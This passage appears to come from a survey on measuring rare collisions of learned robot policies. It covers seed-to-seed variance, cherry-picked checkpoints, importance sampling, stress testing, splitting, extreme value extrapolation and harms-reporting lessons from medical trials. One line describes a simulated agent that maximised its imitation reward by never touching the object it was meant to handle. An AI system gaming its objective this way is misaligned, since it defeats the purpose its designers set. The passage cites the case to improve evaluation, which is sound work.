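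where $p_s$ is the true collision rate of policy $s$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those rates between policies, and the bar is an average over policies. Running more episodes per policy shrinks only the second term, which makes up about 4% of the total in this example. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 1,000 independent episodes. As evidence about the method's average, the 1,000 episodes are worth only about 49 independent ones. Ten times as many episodes per policy would barely reduce the standard error, while twice as many seeds would cut it to 1.4 points.

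A better interval comes from *clustered resampling*, a form of the bootstrap that keeps each policy's episodes together:

1. Draw ten seeds at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each seed drawn, draw 100 of its own episodes with replacement.
3. Calculate the pooled collision rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

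The interval runs from 0% to about 6.5%. The lower end is zero because the bad policy is missing from about 35% of the resamples. Skipping the second step gives almost the same interval, 0% to 6%.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the bootstrap can only reuse policies that the team has already trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that bootstrap intervals from three runs contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. A Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of bad policies is more cautious. If one of ten trained policies is bad, the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

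Differences between seeds can be just as large in real experiments. In *TRACE*, a simulated study of a robot that follows a person, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained five policies with PPO-Lagrangian and tested each on 1,380 episodes. The policies collided in 10.4%, 14.8%, 21.7%, 37.3% and 48.9% of episodes, an average of 26.6%. Treating all 6,900 episodes as independent gives an interval of 25.6% to 27.7%. A *t*-interval from the five rates runs from 6.6% to 46.6%, about 19 times as wide.

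Collisions can cluster within observations and scenes as well as within seeds. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, compares versions with 29 and 18 collisions among 15,357 checks of planned paths. The difference has a p-value of 0.14 if the collisions are independent, but the paper notes that the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the path planned from one observation can collide at several points in time and consecutive observations share a scene. For this comparison, the paper also reports only one result per version and gives no measure of how much another training seed would have changed it.

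### How many seeds would reveal a bad one?

The rule of three applies to seeds as well as episodes, but the exact formula is better for small numbers. If none of five policies is bad, up to 45% of the method's policies could still be bad, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 26% for ten policies and 9.5% for thirty.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple navigation task on which about 5% of training runs with DQN, a standard algorithm, performed very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no such failure about 60% of the time. An experimenter who got ten good runs would overestimate the algorithm's average performance and conclude that performance barely varies between runs.

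A number of seeds that is large enough to estimate an average may be far too small to reveal that a method occasionally produces a dangerous policy. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten seeds for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. This is a sensible way to choose a sample size for comparing averages, but if a method produces a dangerous policy once in twenty training runs, more than half of ten-seed tests would include no dangerous policy.

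### The reliability metrics of Chan and colleagues

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate metrics for differences between training runs and differences between *rollouts*, which are repeated runs of one fixed policy. For each, it measures *dispersion* by the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and *risk* by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes.

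| | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Across training runs | Spread of the middle half of policies | Average of the worst policies |
| Across rollouts of a fixed policy | Spread of the middle half of rollouts | Average of the worst rollouts |

Three more metrics cover instability during a training run, such as sudden drops in performance. Measuring dispersion isn't enough. In the ten-seed example, the interquartile range across policies is zero because the middle half of the policies never collided, but the CVaR at 0.1 is 20%.

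Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs per task, and tested the last policy from each run in 30 rollouts. Two algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on both reliability metrics for fixed policies. In a separate test on 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics. Someone who chose an algorithm by its median performance could therefore end up with a less reliable one. The experiments measured reward, so they don't show whether the same is true of collisions.

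*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used versions of these metrics to compare rewards for programs that defend simulated computer networks. The researchers trained 25 policies for each configuration and evaluated them over 1,000 episodes. The whole project took about 1,478 processor days, which helps explain why so few robotics papers do the same. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2021 that 3 to 10 runs were usual, and many recent papers still use three.

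### Comparing the summaries

The table compares method A, the ten-seed example, with method B, a second invented method whose ten policies each had exactly two collisions in 100 episodes.

| Summary of ten policies | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard deviation | 2.0% ± 6.3% | 2.0% ± 0% |
| Median | 0% | 2% |
| Interquartile mean | 0% | 2% |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 10% | 2% |
| Worst seed | 20% | 2% |
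| Seeds above 5% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The means are equal. Only the standard deviation indicates a possible problem with A, and it doesn't show whether one policy is terrible or several are mediocre.

The *interquartile mean* makes A look like the safer method because it discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for summarising scores over many tasks, where one enormous game score can dominate an ordinary mean. But for collision rates, the worst quarter matters most. If five of 20 policies collided in every episode and the other 15 never did, the interquartile mean would be 0%.

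Patterson and colleagues make the same objection about reward. They found rare catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every task. In a task with a cliff, a few policies learned to jump off it immediately, every time. Leaving out such runs makes the reported number steadier but ignores the algorithm's worst fault. They still consider the interquartile mean useful across collections of tasks where some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

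The choice can also make a large difference on hardware. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested learned policies on 1:18-scale model cars. In the physical lab, the cars collided with each other 4.49 times per 100 metres on average, but the interquartile mean was 2.45. They report both, which is good practice. But the 27 runs behind these figures came from only three trained policies, and the results table doesn't break the results down by policy. The model cars collided at low speed, so neither number measures severe harm.

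The worst seed's collision rate is easy to understand, but it tends to rise as a team trains more policies. Suppose every policy has a true collision rate of 2% and is tested on 100 episodes. The highest measured rate will average about 3.7% among five policies, 4.4% among ten and 5.7% among fifty. Reporting the worst seed would therefore penalise teams that train more seeds. Comparisons of worst seeds need equal numbers of seeds and episodes, and the worst policy should be tested again on fresh episodes.

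CVaR across seeds, the mean collision rate over the worst fixed fraction of seeds, is less sensitive to the number of seeds than the worst seed's rate is, but it adds little when there are few seeds. With five seeds, CVaR at 0.2 equals the worst seed's rate. With 29 accurately measured seeds, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the method's policies have a collision rate no higher than the worst seed's.

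Reporting the share of seeds above a limit is the most direct way to answer the company's question, provided that authors set the limit in advance and give an interval for the share. However, a policy just over the limit still counts the same as one far beyond it.

With ten or fewer seeds, a report has little reason to give only one summary, because it can plot every seed as a dot in the space of a line of text. Each dot can show one policy's collision rate, with its own confidence interval. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a simulated driving study, plots the distribution of returns across seeds. On the hardest setting, its own method had typical returns similar to the standard method's, but a few seeds were catastrophic. Hao's reaching study likewise found that some of the policies trained with the same reward almost never reached the goal.

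### Five policies on the same 1,380 episodes

The main experiment in *TRACE* shows that comparing a few trained policies can take a lot of care. Lyu and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train five policies for a robot that has to follow a person matching a written description. They then added a gate that slows the robot when a small network predicts a high risk of collision. They ran each policy with and without the gate on the same 1,380 episodes, which gave 6,900 pairs of results.

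The pairs aren't independent, because all five policies faced the same situations. Lyu and colleagues therefore resampled episodes, keeping the five paired results for each episode together. The resulting interval shows how the gate's effect on these five policies might vary with other, similar episodes. As they point out, the interval is conditional on the five training runs, so it doesn't show how the gate would work with a policy from a sixth run.

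The gate reduced collisions for all five policies in scenes with look-alike people. But a one-sided sign test gives this result a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with five runs. The five policies also share one pretrained model and differ only in the last stage of training, so they probably vary less than five policies trained from scratch would.

Lyu and colleagues then checked several results by running both versions at the same time on the same machines. They also compared the ungated policy with itself. The table gives changes in the collision rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals where available.

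| Comparison | First evaluation | Both versions run together |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, look-alike people | −3.96 | −3.77 (−4.67 to −2.90) |
| Gate, ambiguous instructions | −0.59 (−1.16 to −0.04) | −0.06 (−0.65 to +0.51) |
| Gate using a learned person detector, look-alike people | −1.09 (−1.80 to −0.36) | −0.22 (−0.96 to +0.52) |
| Policy against itself, look-alike people | not run | −0.29 (−1.52 to +0.98) |

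The main result held up, but two smaller ones disappeared, even though their original intervals excluded zero. Variation between repeated tests of the same policy seems to be the cause. Three evaluations of one unchanged policy gave collision rates of 14.06%, 13.48% and 12.83%. GPU calculations weren't exactly repeatable, and tiny differences in movement grew until only about three quarters of the episodes ended the same way. Results also shifted when the software changed. In the learned-detector test, every gated evaluation came after its ungated counterpart, so Lyu and colleagues couldn't separate this shift from the gate's effect.

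Resampling episodes from a single evaluation doesn't capture this kind of variation. Running both versions together removes much of the drift, and comparing a policy with itself shows how large a difference can appear even when the policy is the same. In one such comparison, the collision rates differed by 1.38 points.

Results on physical robots also vary between tests. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that when the same policies were retested on a low-cost arm with the objects in the same positions, 40 of 100 repeated attempts changed from success to failure or vice versa. Repeated training can also give different results. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), four of five pairs of training runs with identical configurations differed more than twofold in cost at some point during training. Publishing a seed therefore doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce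 the policy.

### Choosing a seed or checkpoint after seeing the results

Training usually produces many *checkpoints*, copies of the policy saved along the way. Testing them all and reporting only the best can make a method look much safer than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true collision rate of 3%, and a team tests each on a separate set of 100 episodes. The lowest measured rate will average about 0.4%, and there is a 62% chance that it will be zero. The effect is smaller if the checkpoints behave alike and share test episodes.

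Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of selection distorted published comparisons of game-playing methods. A method called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's evaluation protocol resembled reporting the best score reached during training. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL's published results.

Researchers can avoid the problem by always testing the last checkpoint, as Chan and colleagues did, or by choosing a checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its results on another. Lyu and colleagues did the second in scenes with only one person to follow. For each training run, they chose between two versions of the policy by their collision rates on half of the episodes. On the other half, the chosen versions collided in 4.81% of episodes and the original policies in 5.01%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

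Their gate's threshold is less reassuring. At the chosen value, 0.868, the collision rate with look-alike people fell by 3.96 points, but at four nearby values it fell by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. They chose the threshold using some of the same 1,380 episodes. The repeat evaluation rules out a single lucky test, but it used the same policies and episodes, so the reduction could be smaller on new policies or episodes.

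Choosing the best seed is reasonable when the aim is to deploy a single policy. The team in the ten-seed example should discard the policy with 20 collisions, and it then needs to test the policy it keeps on fresh episodes. Its paper should still report all ten seeds, because readers who use the method will have to do the same screening. To claim that training ten policies and keeping the best is reliable, the team has to repeat that whole procedure several times.

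Screening reliably catches only policies that fail often. A 100-episode test will almost certainly catch a policy that collides in 20% of episodes, but it will often miss one that collides in 1%.

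## Can rare failures be found without millions of random episodes?

Random testing is a slow way to find failures that happen once in 100,000 episodes. Researchers can find them much sooner by concentrating tests on situations where the policy is likely to fail. The share of failed tests is then far higher than the failure rate in deployment, so researchers have to correct it before using it to estimate that rate.

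Finding a failure is much easier than estimating how often failures happen. An engineer who wants to fix a robot can start from a single example, even if it came from an unusual search. A hospital deciding whether the robot is safe enough needs a failure rate that includes the kinds of failure the search never reached. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper bound on the rate, because the rule of three applies only when the episodes are a random sample of deployment.

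### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* turns the results of targeted tests into a rate. The tester draws difficult situations more often than they occur in deployment, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $d(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in deployment, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test.

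Suppose that hard situations, such as someone stepping out from behind a door, make up 1% of deployment, and that the robot fails in 5% of them. A team runs 1,000 episodes, all in hard situations, and sees about 50 failures. Hard situations are 100 times as common in the test as in deployment, so each failure has a weight of 0.01. The estimated deployment failure rate is 50 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.05%. The raw 5% applies only to hard situations and is 100 times too high for deployment. With random testing, the team would need about 100,000 episodes to see 50 failures.

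The estimate leaves out failures in ordinary situations. If the robot also fails in 0.1% of those, its true failure rate is about 0.15%, three times the estimate, and no one could tell this from the 1,000 targeted episodes. The formula is right on average only if the test could draw any situation in which the robot can fail.

The team could therefore draw half of its episodes from the normal deployment mix. But the estimate would then be noisy, because a single failure in an ordinary situation would have a weight of 2 and raise it by 0.2 percentage points. Showing that ordinary situations add less than 0.05% would still take about 6,000 random episodes without a failure. Targeting reduces the number of episodes needed only for dangers that the team, or its software, can identify in advance.

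An estimate that misses one kind of failure can also look precise. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a simple case with two separate failure regions. For example, suppose sideways pushes on a walking robot follow a normal distribution, and the robot falls if a push exceeds 4 standard deviations from the left or 3 from the right. The true fall rate is about 0.14%. A team that samples pushes centred on 4 standard deviations from the left will get an estimate of about 0.003%, 44 times too low. Repeating the test will give nearly the same answer, because the samples almost never include a hard push from the right.

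### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Often nobody can list the hard situations in advance. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict them. They tested a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling and a simulated car that has to avoid the walls of randomly generated tracks. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely for a network to learn from its falls.

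Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, and the training log already contained their episodes. Uesato and colleagues used this log to train a failure predictor, which estimates the probability of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

To search for a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, drawing poses in proportion to the square root of the predicted probability. Sampling in proportion to the probability itself would produce more falls, but the few falls from apparently safe poses would carry very large weights.

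| Task | Goal | Random episodes | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Find one failure (median agent) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car | Find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Car | Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, the predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but it cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. Estimating the rate takes more episodes because they have to cover all the ways the agent falls. The estimate is also fairly loose, since the goal was to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues checked it against 20 million random episodes, so there is good evidence that it worked on this task.

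Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because it found no failures in any of the 36. The predictor-guided test picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

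The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of weaker agents. If the final agent has a new weakness, the predictor will give a low probability of failure to the situations that expose it, the test will rarely include them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it can't reveal a new weakness that is too rare for the random test to find.

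### Do old failures predict new ones?

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives some evidence on this assumption. The researchers tested three learned agents in simulation: one that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid upright and one that drives from camera images. They reran many of the situations in the training logs with the final version of each agent. It succeeded in about 60% of the recorded failures in the parking and humanoid tasks, and about 40% in the driving task.

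Not all of these changes reflect improvement. In the humanoid and driving tasks, a similar number of recorded successes had become failures. Some outcomes vary by chance, and the agents' weaknesses may also have shifted during training, so a list of old failures is a poor substitute for testing the final agent.

The logs were still useful for learning general patterns. Xu and colleagues used them to train a *world model*, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold, and then ran the agent in the 50 situations that looked most dangerous. The table gives the average number of failures found with each predictor's best search procedure, excluding those already in the log.

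| Task | World model | Best other learned predictor | Random situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | under 1 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | under 1 |

The advantage over the best other predictor could be due to chance on the humanoid task, but the advantage over random testing is large on all three tasks. In driving, the final agent failed in 12.8% of the situations from its training log. At that rate, 50 situations would give about six failures rather than fewer than one. The logged tracks were presumably harder than the randomly generated ones, so the size of the advantage over random testing in driving depends on what counts as a random situation.

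Counting only new failures also makes a large difference. On the driving task, one search procedure produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of failures in the log. The study doesn't estimate failure rates, and its failures were fairly common, so it supports using training logs to search for failures more than to measure very rare events.

### Weighted tests of recent robot policies

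In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure failure rates. They simulated a Go2 four-legged robot walking over bumps and hollows. At each step, a risk model scored 10,000 possible pieces of terrain, and the simulator sampled dangerous ones more often.

The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 0.0358%, or about 1 in 2,800, based on 119,990 episodes. Random terrain would have produced about 43 failures in that many episodes, while the targeted test produced at least 681. After further training, the failure rate fell to 0.0147%. Failures included getting stuck and running out of time as well as falls and hard contacts, so these rates don't measure severe harm.

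The weights in this test can vary enormously, because each episode's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If each step's weight were either 0.8 or 1.25, the total after 30 steps could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 800. A few episodes could then dominate the estimate. The usual check is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

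It equals the number of episodes if all the weights are the same, and it shrinks as they become more uneven.

He and colleagues also ran weighted tests on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. In 50 trials, the estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original policy (95% interval 6.22% to 16.72%) and 3.72% for the improved one (1.31% to 6.63%). The effective sample size was only 12.44.

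This low figure seems to conflict with the original policy's interval, which is narrower than 50 random trials would give. The interval is probably narrow because most failures occurred in scenes that the test oversampled, so they had small weights. One failure in a rarely sampled scene could have changed the estimate a lot. An interval calculated by resampling the same 50 trials can't reflect that risk if no such failure occurred, so readers need this figure as well as the interval.

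The test could also miss some failures because the same risk model selected the test scenes and determined when the robot should use its specially trained policy. If the model wrongly rated a scene as safe, the robot would use its original policy there, and the test would rarely include that scene.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A second learned agent controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a higher one if the disturbances were likely. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

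$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

where each $a$ is a disturbance, each $s$ is a state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failures. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method to find likely near-collisions in a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, but the simulator has to report how probable each disturbance is.

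The method therefore assumes that those probabilities are realistic. If the simulator makes large sensor errors too likely, the search will concentrate on failures that rarely happen. The failure rate can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If one sequence of events that ends in failure has a probability of one in a million and 1,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million, the failure rate is about 100 times the probability of the most likely sequence.

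*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on two trained driving policies in a simple highway simulator. A learned adversary drove another car and tried to cause a crash. A crash counted as valid only if the adversary had left a safe distance, so that the policy had time to react. The adversary's reward didn't depend on how likely its manoeuvres were. After training the adversary, Humeniuk and colleagues replayed its manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. Adding this step found 60–70% more valid failures than using the adversary alone. About 200 distinct failures per policy fell into roughly 12 patterns.

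The number of valid failures depends on the definition of a safe distance. The formula in *Dynasto* assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and equal braking for both cars. If both are travelling at 90 km/h, it requires a gap of only 10 metres. With a one-second reaction time, the required gap would be 30 metres, and some of the failures counted as valid might no longer qualify.

### Multilevel splitting

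*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose that 10% of episodes bring a robot within one metre of a person. The tester copies those episodes up to the moment when the robot crossed the one-metre line, discards the rest, and reruns the copies from there with new random events. If 10% of the reruns come within half a metre, the tester copies those, and so on until contact. With thresholds $\epsilon_1 > \dots > \epsilon_K = 0$ for the minimum clearance $m$, the collision rate is

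$$\Pr(m < 0) = \Pr(m < \epsilon_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(m < \epsilon_k \mid m < \epsilon_{k-1})$$

If each of four steps has a 10% probability, the collision rate is 1 in 10,000. Running 1,000 episodes per step takes 4,000 episodes, while 4,000 random episodes would produce 0.4 collisions on average. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes roughly 100,000 samples with splitting, compared with 10 million random samples for a typical error of 10%.

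The tester doesn't have to choose the thresholds in advance. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a version that discards a fixed share of episodes at each step and sets the threshold accordingly. However, the simulator has to be able to restart from a saved moment, and restarting this way is rarely practical on a real robot.

Splitting needs a score that shows how close an episode is to failure. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the humanoid fell, so they didn't expect splitting to work for them. The score also has to show how close an episode is to every kind of failure. Suppose a robot usually collides while squeezing past people, but occasionally because its camera fails in an open room. The first step would discard most episodes in open rooms, often before the camera could fail. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation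 method for reliability analysis* that when there are several kinds of failure, the samples can get trapped around one of them and give an inaccurate estimate.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Extreme value theory* estimates the rate of collisions from near misses, so the test doesn't have to include a collision. The tester chooses a clearance threshold $u$ and fits a curve to how far the closest episodes fall below it. A standard theorem, which *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for independent observations from one distribution, says that far enough into the tail this curve approaches a generalised Pareto distribution. The estimated collision rate is then

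$$\Pr(\text{collision}) = \Pr(m < u)\left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the curve's scale and $\xi$ its shape. If $\xi$ is 0, the second factor becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$.

The result can be extremely sensitive to the shape parameter. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 episodes (5%) are near misses, with a clearance below 0.3 metres, and that the fitted scale is 0.05 metres.

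| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 191,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,200 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish reliably between these rows. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes, from studies of recorded driving, that the estimated collision rate depends heavily on the near-miss measure and other analysis choices.

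Extrapolation assumes that collisions come from the same process as near misses. If a robot gives people plenty of room but can't detect glass doors, its near misses with people can't be used to estimate how often it will hit a door.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used a small test to predict the worst failure in a larger set of layouts for a learned policy that crosses a simulated grid. They scored each layout by how far the policy's expected return fell short of the best possible, drew a line through the ten highest scores, and extended it to make the prediction. The prediction was usually too optimistic because the small test usually missed the layouts with many traps, which made up about 0.15% of all layouts. A test of 96 layouts has about an 87% chance of including none of them, while a set of 1,920 has about a 94% chance of including at least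 one.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed the grid task to cause this error, but they also found it in data they hadn't designed. When they used the method to predict the highest probability that a language model would start its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word, the prediction was too low for all eleven models.

Researchers have applied extreme value theory to much larger datasets from public roads. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study by Anis and colleagues that estimated crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from near misses recorded by automated vehicles' sensors. These estimates describe traffic at particular places, so they don't give the failure rate of a driving policy.

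### What to disclose

A paper that reports "50 failures in 1,000 tests" or "no failures found" after a targeted search is hard to interpret without further details.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Search budget | The humanoid search took 33 episodes, but the predictor learned from about 200,000 training episodes. A buyer without the training log couldn't repeat it at that cost. |
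| Sampling distribution | Readers need to know how often each situation occurs in deployment and in the test, and which situations the test could never include. |
| Weights | Without them, nobody can convert the number of failures into a rate or see whether a few episodes dominate it. |
| Effective sample size | It shows how uneven the weights are, but authors should also give an interval for the failure rate. |
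| Simulator validation | A failure might exist only in the simulator. |

The search budget should include abandoned searches and every episode used to train a predictor or an adversary. Authors should also report the number of distinct failures, since a search can keep finding the same one. For splitting, they should report the score, the thresholds and the results of several independent runs. For extrapolation, they should report how much the estimate changes with the threshold and the near-miss measure.

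He and colleagues report most of this for their weighted tests, including the formula for the weights, the number of episodes and how they calculated the intervals. They also say that their hardware intervals leave out errors in the risk model and the effect of choosing a threshold for switching policies.

Validating the simulator is particularly important for targeted tests, because a search for failures will also find errors in the simulator. If the simulated floor is too slippery at one joint angle, a search may return hundreds of falls at that angle. Authors should rerun a random selection of the failures on a real robot where that is safe, or in a different simulator, and report how many happen again. They should do the same with some of the successes, since the simulator may also miss failures that occur on the real robot.

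## What should a paper's safety report contain?

Researchers who want to report collisions can draw on several published recommendations. Each covers part of what a reader needs, but none deals mainly with rare, severe failures.

### Existing recommendations for robot tests

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, set out best practices for testing learned policies on physical robots. They ask researchers to write the success criteria before the first trial and to have someone else score the trials. To show how scorers can disagree, they describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two of them scored the trial as a failure and a third as a success.

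They also recommend giving every policy the same starting conditions, alternating policies so that the scorer doesn't know which one is running, analysing the results statistically, describing common and surprising failures, and releasing the data from the test runs. Using the same starting conditions also helps detect changes in the lab. One shirt-folding policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8, from the same starting positions, after someone reorganised the room.

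Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the scorer answer a yes-or-no question about collisions for each trial. In a pancake-flipping example, three policies collided in 0 of 18, 2 of 17 and 0 of 23 trials. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 in 17 is wide, at about 3% to 34%, yet they set no minimum number of trials. Their sample report, on a robot that puts an energy bar on a tray, describes one policy as tending to fumble the bar and the other as tending to put it in the wrong place. It doesn't treat collisions with other items as failures or give the number of collisions, if there were any.

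They also propose *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about measurements over time. Software can score each run by how far it was from breaking a rule. If the rule is that clearance $d(t)$ must always stay above 0.1 metres, the score is

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 0.1$$

which is the minimum clearance less the threshold. The method could therefore produce a near-miss measure for every episode, although the paper's worked examples use it for contact with a table and the height of a grasp.

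Pham and colleagues recommend that navigation papers state whether the simulator lets the robot slide after contact, report the share of successful episodes that involved contact using the simulator's own flag, and report both collision steps and collision events. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results, only three state the sliding setting. These additions take very little work because the simulator already produces the data. They don't cover the force of a contact, differences between training seeds or the number of episodes needed.

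For tests of robot hands, Abuelsamen proposes 100 real trials to measure one success rate, enough to keep the interval within about ten percentage points on either side, and 57 matched pairs to detect a 20-point difference between two policies. The Toyota Research Institute used 50 hardware runs and 200 simulated runs per task, policy and condition in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). These numbers suit success rates much better than rare collisions, because even 200 runs without a collision leave an upper bound of 1.5% on the collision rate. Nobody has yet run Abuelsamen's protocol, and none of its seven rows is for collisions.

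One of Abuelsamen's principles is to judge a policy with a measure it never optimised, which is just as useful for collisions. In one method the survey describes, a simulated body could maximise its reward for imitating a person by never touching the object it was supposed to handle. Similarly, if a training penalty depends only on the distance from the gripper to an obstacle, the policy may learn to keep the gripper clear but let the robot's elbow hit the obstacle. A safety test that reuses the same distance calculation will miss this collision.

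A second survey of robot hands, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), proposes a record that includes contact-force limits, object damage, operating hours, human takeovers and repairs. Its example targets for a kitchen robot cover success, takeovers, availability and cycle time, but don't limit how often or how hard the robot may hit a cook. The survey leaves those limits to separate safety layers, such as caps on speed and force, which also need testing.

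### Lessons from medical trials

Medicine has had a similar problem with papers that report benefits and leave out harms. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs were missing from the published reports. CONSORT, a set of reporting rules for randomised trials, dates from 1996. Its organisers added a separate checklist for harms in 2004, but reporting improved only slightly, and compliance with half of the items was still no more than 50%.

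The organisers have since moved harms into the main checklist. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out 30 items, under which authors state their objectives for both benefits and harms, explain how they defined and assessed harms, list all harms in each group, and weigh them against the benefits.

Several of the detailed rules in Junqueira and colleagues apply almost directly to robots:

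- Authors should report zero events if they looked for a harm and found none. Otherwise readers can't tell a clean result from a missing one.
- Authors shouldn't omit harms below a frequency threshold, such as 5% of participants. That rule would remove most of the collisions that matter here.
- Combining mild and serious harms can hide the serious ones, as when a trial counts migraines as headaches. Total collision counts have the same problem.
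- The observation period has to be long enough. One trial checked for a clotting reaction to the drug heparin on days 1 to 5, although the reaction appears between days 5 and 14. A robot test that ends on arrival will similarly miss a stack of boxes that falls two seconds later.
- Some trials give everyone the drug beforehand and exclude people who react badly. Authors should report those harms too. Discarding bad training seeds before the official test is the robotics equivalent.

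Junqueira and colleagues also advise against the word "safe", because it can suggest that an intervention causes no harm. By that standard, "collision-free success rate" is a better column heading in a results table than "safe success rate", because a robot that avoids every collision in a test can still be dangerous.

Medicine also shows that publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee better reports. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials against the 2022 harms checklist and found that none followed it adequately and that median adherence was 50%. Seven of the eight predate the checklist, so the result reflects earlier habits more than the checklist's effect. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery fully defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms.

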